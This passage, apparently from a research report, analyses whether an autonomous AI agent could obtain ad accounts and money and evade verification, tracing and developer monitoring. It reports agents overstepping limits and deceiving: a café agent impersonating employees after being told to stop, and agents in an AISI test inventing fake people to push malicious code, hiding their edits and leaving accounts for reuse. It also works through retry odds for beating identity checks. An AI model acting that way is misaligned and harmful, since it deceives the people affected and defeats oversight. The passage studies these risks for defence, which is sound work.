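Stone is right that the deletions protected some users, but they also made the library a poor measure of the problem. Suppose a platform has 10,000 scam ads, of which 500 match the words regulators search for. Deleting those 500 removes only 5% of the scam ads, but the regulators' searches would no longer find any. The questionnaire for nurses probably wouldn't match any of those words, so deletions like these would be unlikely to catch it.

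### Linking ads to one another

Investigators can sometimes link ads to one another even when every payer's name is false, because large operations reuse websites, wording and pictures. *The Scam Ad Machine* (Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Gen Digital did this in a study of 14.5 million ads collected through Meta's library.

Ten advertisers ran more than half of the scam ads, but those ads received about 58 million of the 304 million views, or 19%, assuming both figures cover the same countries. Removing these advertisers might therefore have cut exposure by only about a fifth.

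The names of payers and beneficiaries kept changing or disappearing, but the same web domains and address patterns reappeared, which helped Gen Digital link advertisers that seemed unrelated. In several cases, Meta removed one ad while others with the same domain and message stayed up until their campaigns ended. The researchers relied on EU and UK transparency rules and couldn't have done this study in a country without them.

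Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, copied news websites and bought Facebook ads to undermine support for Ukraine. Investigators identified it in September 2022, and Meta linked it to two Russian companies that December, according to Reset Tech, which has tracked the campaign from the start. The EU imposed sanctions on one of the companies, the Social Design Agency, in July 2023.

The campaign kept running ads anyway. In *Influence by Design*, Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) examined more than 8,000 that ran on Facebook between August 2023 and October 2024. They estimated that the campaign paid Meta at least $338,000 for ads in the EU after the sanctions, or roughly $40 per ad, and received more than 123,000 clicks. All of these ads had passed Meta's review, many of them well over a year after some of the first reports about the campaign.

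Researchers found the ads through Meta's library, and a 2024 leak of the agency's internal files helped confirm who had made them. Bouchaud and colleagues used software that recognises near-identical pictures to match 76 of the agency's cartoons to 360 ads. The agency had turned most of the matched cartoons into ads within a week of drawing them. Meta deletes library entries after a year, so the comparison was possible only because outside groups had saved copies.

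The payers' names didn't help trace the buyer, since the agency seems to have generated them at random, with results such as "Prof. Abel Johns". The leaked files also didn't show how its payments got around the sanctions. Researchers could name the company behind the ads, but not the bank or card used to pay for them.

Removing individual pages didn't stop the campaign either. After Meta took down a page called "Ytyqyq online shop", 75 others with the same name were still active, according to DFRLab's *Doppelganger targets Ukrainian and French audiences via Facebook ads* (2024).

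An agent can easily write new text and make new pictures for every ad, so matching ads by their text and pictures may become less useful. If the agent runs several campaigns, the websites, payment methods and wallets they share should be more reliable clues, because these take more work to replace.

### How many people see the ad first

Before the platform removes an ad, the number of views is roughly:

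views per hour × hours until removal

The $300 campaign buys 30,000 views, and the total stops growing when the budget runs out. The ad gets 625 views an hour if the platform spreads them evenly over 48 hours, or 5,000 an hour if the agent spends the whole budget in six hours.

| Time until removal | Views if spread over 48 hours | Views if spread over 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 625 | 5,000 |
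| 6 hours | 3,750 | 30,000 |
| 24 hours | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 48 hours | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Removing the ad after a day halves the slower campaign but has no effect on the faster one. Fraudsters seem to understand this, since more than two-thirds of the ads in some of the schemes Auer and colleagues studied ran for less than a day.

Meta had removed 62% of the 634,041 fraudulent or problematic ads in that study by the time the researchers collected their data. But together the ads had already reached EU users about a billion times, counting each person once for every ad they saw.

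Finding out who was responsible usually takes much longer than removing the ad. For the 2016 Russian purchases, it took more than two years from the first ad.

### What deters software

Tracing can still prevent future ads if buyers fear the consequences. Suppose someone could make $5,000 from a scam ad, with a 2% chance of a prosecution that would cost them the equivalent of $500,000. Their expected loss is $10,000, so the ad isn't worth running. If they live somewhere the police won't arrest them, the expected loss is close to zero and the ad becomes attractive.

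Meta's lawsuits against deceptive advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam show that tracing can identify buyers. Meta also suspended the advertisers' payment methods and blocked their websites, according to The Hacker News. But identifying a buyer doesn't always lead to an arrest or stop the ads. US prosecutors charged seven people over a stock scam that used Facebook and Instagram ads, and the FBI seized $214 million, yet the suspects were believed to be still at large abroad when Horwitz reported on the case. Sanctions didn't stop the Social Design Agency from advertising.

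A court can't imprison an AI agent, and an agent acting alone may have little to lose except its accounts and the money in its wallet. It might still avoid a campaign that would fail if detected early. The risk of being traced a month later would deter it only if it had further plans that exposure could spoil, or if it wanted to avoid being shut down or retrained.

The threat of punishment can still deter the people around an agent. Someone who rents out an account or lends the agent their identity risks prosecution. An owner who might be held responsible for an agent's ads has a reason to limit its permissions and check what it does. But punishing an owner who took sensible precautions would be unfair and wouldn't affect the agent.

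Tracing can also help even if it doesn't deter the buyer. Arresting a fraudster stops one person, but many copies of the garden centre's agent may be running other businesses' ad accounts. If the investigation reaches the company that made the underlying model, and the logs still exist, the company can look for the same behaviour elsewhere and try to correct it in every copy it controls.

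## How far the record of fraud carries over to an AI agent

Most of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from fraudsters who got past them. One could argue from this that the checks won't stop a capable AI agent, because fraudsters pass them every day and the agent can do anything online that a fraudster can. This argument matters mainly for an agent acting alone, which has to get an account and money by itself, since a delegated agent's operator has already passed the checks.

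### What fraudsters' success proves

Many fraudsters pass the checks, but that doesn't show how likely any one of them is to pass. If 10,000 fraudsters applied for ad accounts and the platform stopped 95% of them, each applicant would have only a one in 20 chance, but the 500 who passed could still run an enormous number of scam ads. Google and Meta publish totals of removed ads, but those totals don't show how many applicants fail.

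The record of fraud also reflects how strictly platforms enforce their rules, and that carries over well to an AI agent. Meta's practice of waiting for eight fraud flags before blocking a small advertiser would help an agent as much as a criminal. Where the law forced Meta to be stricter, as in Taiwan, fraudsters had less success, and an agent presumably would too.

The claim that an agent can do whatever a fraudster can is weaker, because fraudsters are people with faces, phones and birth certificates, and they often know others who will lend them theirs. An agent has to find a substitute for each of these.

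### Tests of getting money and accounts

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The AI would need money and accounts to do this, so some of the tasks resemble the steps in buying an ad. In one task the agent has to pass a financial service's know-your-customer checks, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

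According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The top models were best at getting computing power and money. They did worse at installing copies of themselves on new machines and keeping those copies running, but an agent can buy ads without doing either.

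The 60% is an average over many kinds of task, not a pass rate for identity checks. AISI also warns that the tasks are simplified and that a model might pass them and still fail in the real world. But the results cover only models released up to October 2025, and today's models are considerably more capable.

Success rates on separate tasks are also a poor guide to whether an agent can complete a whole purchase. Suppose an agent has to get an email address, a phone number, a funded wallet and an ad account, and succeeds at each step 60% of the time. It would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). With three independent attempts at each step, it would succeed at each one 94% of the time and complete all four 77% of the time. Single-attempt scores therefore greatly understate the danger from an agent that can try again.

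Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence that AI can replicate by itself as "speculative" because the two studies they found conflicted. RepliBench's original results counted as evidence against it. Neither study showed an agent getting through a realistic series of obstacles without human help. They caution that their rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is.

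Agents also make odd mistakes with money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that could buy data through x402, the stablecoin protocol. When a seller asked for a second payment for data they had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. An agent that makes this kind of mistake could lose its budget to a dishonest account reseller before running any ads.

### Agents with real accounts and real shops

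Public experiments are messier than these tests but closer to the task. In AI Village, run by the group AI Digest, several agents use their own computers to work together on open-ended goals. The agents raised $2,000 in their first season, in 2025, according to AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a fundraising page and a Twitter account, while the slightly older Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to set up a fundraising page and failed.

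When the Village's agents later tried to recruit people for a survey, ordinary defences against spam stopped them before anyone asked for an identity document. Twitter suspended some of their accounts, Discord showed them CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out software) that they couldn't solve, and Reddit's security system blocked them. AI Digest reported that a verification email from Hacker News never arrived. A human upgraded their survey account to a $59-a-month plan.

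Agents from late 2025 did much better on long, open-ended goals than those from early that year, according to the AI Village blog. OpenAI's o3 had often abandoned its task or hallucinated that it had a phone or a budget, but GPT-5.2 had not shown these problems.

In 2026 the San Francisco startup Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of two businesses. One of the agents, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by video call with its camera off and hired two people. When an applicant asked about the camera, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. But Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna says it can't create accounts on sites such as Hacker News, even with permission.

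The other agent, Mona, uses Google's Gemini to run a café in Stockholm. It got an outdoor seating permit through a police website that didn't require BankID, an electronic ID used in Sweden, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026). The police had sent back its first application, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen. Mona also emailed the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After the company told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

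Mona's emails show that an agent may borrow a human identity without being told to, but not that the identity would pass a check.

Anthropic's coding agent has also run real ads. In Technically's *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month*, it was given a Meta ad account and a credit card. It kept no memory from one day to the next, so each morning it read its own daily logs. This shows that an agent can manage an account for weeks. But like Luna and Mona, it was a delegated agent with a legal person behind it, so we learn little from this case about how an agent acting alone would get an account.

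### Fake people on GitHub

The closest case to an agent acting alone appeared by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether agents could find protected data in a simulated computer network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

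In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so the incident is better evidence about an agent's own behaviour than a test that assigns it the role of a criminal. The agents had also got past the sort of sign-up page that stopped earlier agents in AI Village. But GitHub lets people open a free account without showing an ID or paying, so the incident shows that agents can invent people but doesn't show that those people could pass a platform's advertiser verification.

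The deception also failed. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the activity had gone on for about three days, long enough for a small ad campaign to finish.

### Where an agent is weaker than a fraudster

An agent acting alone has no legal name, face or banking history. Know-your-customer rules assume a human account holder, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in purchases by AI agents, notes that it is unclear who the customer would be if an agent held the account. The customer could be the person who set up the agent or the company that made the model. A bank that can't determine who its customer is has a good reason to refuse the account.

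Unlike a human fraudster at a keyboard, an agent can also look like software. Banks have started using this to block agents, including ones whose users gave them a password. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, thinks the numbers are small because few customers use agents in their finances, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps*. The numbers also leave out any agents that Schwab fails to recognise.

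Human helpers can fill some of these gaps. Two people agreed to work for Luna knowing it was an AI, but a company guaranteed their pay. A stranger asked to pass a face check for an unknown customer would have much more reason to refuse.

Unlike a fraudster, an AI agent also has a developer who may be reading its work. If the agent runs on a company's servers, that company can look for suspicious activity, refuse requests and switch the agent off, even if the agent has its own money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls it a misconception that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent autonomous, since an administrator can still shut down the servers the agent runs on.

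This protection doesn't cover open models, which anyone can download and run on a rented machine where the developer can't monitor them. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, an ability that developers can monitor today may be available without monitoring within a year.

### Where an agent is stronger

Many copies of an agent can fill in forms at once, all night and at little cost, and they can share what they get. In AISI's test, agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left, so a single success served several of them. A human gang can share accounts too, but its members have to trust each other and split the profits.

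An agent might also produce more consistent paperwork than the criminals who fooled ChoicePoint. A careful agent could give an invented firm a website, invoices and correspondence that all agreed. Current agents are uneven at keeping details consistent. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and the agents in AI Village had trouble working out which of them owned their survey account.

With no prison to fear, an agent could keep trying after a failure that would frighten a human into stopping.

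### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose an agent has only a 5% chance of passing an identity check. If it makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a check stops 19 of every 20 attempts and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries 50 times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting through at least once.

The attempts are independent only if one failure has no effect on the others. In practice, an agent is likely to reuse a device, document or payment method, and platforms look for such links. Google, for example, looks for shared payment methods. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, says its software looks for suspicious patterns across devices, accounts and sessions (Help Net Security, *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity*, 2026).

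Suppose an agent plans to make 50 attempts with five cards, using each card ten times. If the platform blocks a card after one failed attempt, the agent can fail only five times before it runs out of cards.

| Separate cards behind the 50 attempts | Attempts that count | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 92% |
| 10 | 10 | 40% |
| 5 | 5 | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% |

A weakness shared by all the agent's attempts has a similar effect, even if the platform never links them. For example, if half of all platforms use a live face check that the agent can never pass, and the rest use a weaker check that it passes 10% of the time, its average chance on a single attempt is 5%. But if it picks one platform at random and tries 50 times, its chance of passing at least once is only about 50%, because every attempt fails on half the platforms.

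Failures can also expose the agent. If each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that the developer or the platform notices the agent and stops it for good, the agent's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 34%, however many attempts it plans. Good monitoring can therefore make an imperfect identity check much more effective.

The agent could avoid all this by renting an account for $30 or less, as Horwitz did, so an agent with money would have little reason to attempt a check 50 times.

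Platforms can combine several checks, an approach the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls defence-in-depth. Three independent checks that each miss 30% of bad buyers would together miss 2.7%. But the checks on an ad buyer often rely on the same identity. A stolen name that passes the bank's checks may also pass advertiser verification and then appear in the ad library, so passing one check makes it easier to pass the others.

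### A scam for three days or influence for six months

Scammers usually need to reach many people before the platform removes their ads. An agent seeking quiet influence might instead need to reach a few people with ads that stay up for months. For example, an agent acting alone might run one paid questionnaire for nurses, at $300 a month for six months, to learn about a hospital's managers. The questionnaire would break no advertising rule, and the agent would never need a second account.

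| Check | Scammer with 1,000 ads for three days | Agent with one lawful ad for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Verification with a 30-day deadline | Arrives too late | Arrives during the campaign |
| Review of the ad's content | May find a banned claim | Probably finds nothing |
| Search for repeated ads | Has plenty to find | Has one ad to find |
| Higher auction prices | Can remove the profit | Only reduce the number of views |
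| Payment | Has to work for a few days | Has to work every month |
| Public ad library | May lose the ad before anyone looks | Shows the ad for six months |

Checks for volume or banned content are much weaker against the agent. If a platform rechecks one in every 1,000 live ads each day, there is a 95% chance that it will recheck at least one of the scammer's ads over the three days. The chance that it will recheck the agent's ad over six months is about 16%, and the reviewer would probably approve the ad again.

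Checks that follow an account over time work better against the agent than against the scammer, because the agent needs its account for longer. Suppose an account obtained under a false or borrowed identity has a 10% chance of being lost each month, because the victim notices, the helper backs out or the platform asks for new documents. The account then has a 99% chance of lasting the three days the scammer needs, but only a 53% chance of lasting the six months the agent needs. The agent would also leave six months of payments, server logs and answers from nurses, any of which might make somebody curious.

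New accounts can be banned even when their owners are honest. Mojo Dojo's *Meta Deployed AI and It Is Killing Our Agency* complains that Meta banned new work accounts between five minutes and ten hours after the agency's staff uploaded genuine government IDs. One agency's complaint can't show how common this is. But while a scammer with 100 accounts would barely notice one wrongful ban, an AI agent that had found only one person willing to lend an ID could lose months of preparation.

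An account that lasts beyond its first weeks builds up a record of paid bills and approved ads, which helps the agent because platforms treat that record as a sign of honesty. After 90 days the account would be old enough to target ads at an uploaded list on Google, but the $1,800 it spent over six months would still be far below Google's minimum spend.

The fraud record is therefore a poor guide to whether the questionnaire would succeed. It shows that buyers can get an account for a few days, but it provides much less evidence about whether an account that nobody has reason to suspect could last for months under a false identity.

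### A serious obstacle or a minor cost

Some people in finance and fraud prevention see a verified human as the main safeguard. Artem Popov, Sumsub's head of fraud prevention, argues that the problem is anonymity, not automation. Without a real person behind an agent that can move money and open accounts, he says, fraud could become almost impossible to control. Popov has a commercial interest in this view, because Sumsub sells a product that can demand a live face check at risky moments, such as when someone opens an account or moves a large sum. But Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, takes a similar view. IBTimes UK reported that he wants a human involved whenever money leaves an account.

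Others expect agents to avoid the problem or become capable enough to overcome it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) accepts that agents have trouble using banks because they aren't natural persons. It proposes that an agent earn cryptocurrency and spend it directly on the computing power it needs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) named identity checks as one of the few remaining barriers to agents replicating, and warned that these barriers could fall within the next few generations of models.

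Cryptocurrency works better for buying computing power than for buying ads. An agent can pay a willing cloud company from its wallet, but to advertise on Google or Meta it would still need a reseller or a card in somebody's name, so the identity problem remains.

The prediction that better models will pass identity checks is plausible for the parts that test skill, such as solving CAPTCHAs, filling in forms, writing emails and building convincing websites. Agents have improved quickly at several of these. But being more capable doesn't put a model on a national register or in a bank's records, so to pass a check against those it would need a real person's identity, either stolen or lent.

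Popov's view is therefore more convincing where a platform checks outside records, compares them with a live face and repeats the check when the account changes hands or starts behaving differently. Where a platform accepts an email address and a card, or tolerates resellers who don't ask for a name or a document, identity is a minor barrier. Meta has been both strict and lax at the same time, since the accounts Horwitz rented could reach users in the US but not in Taiwan.
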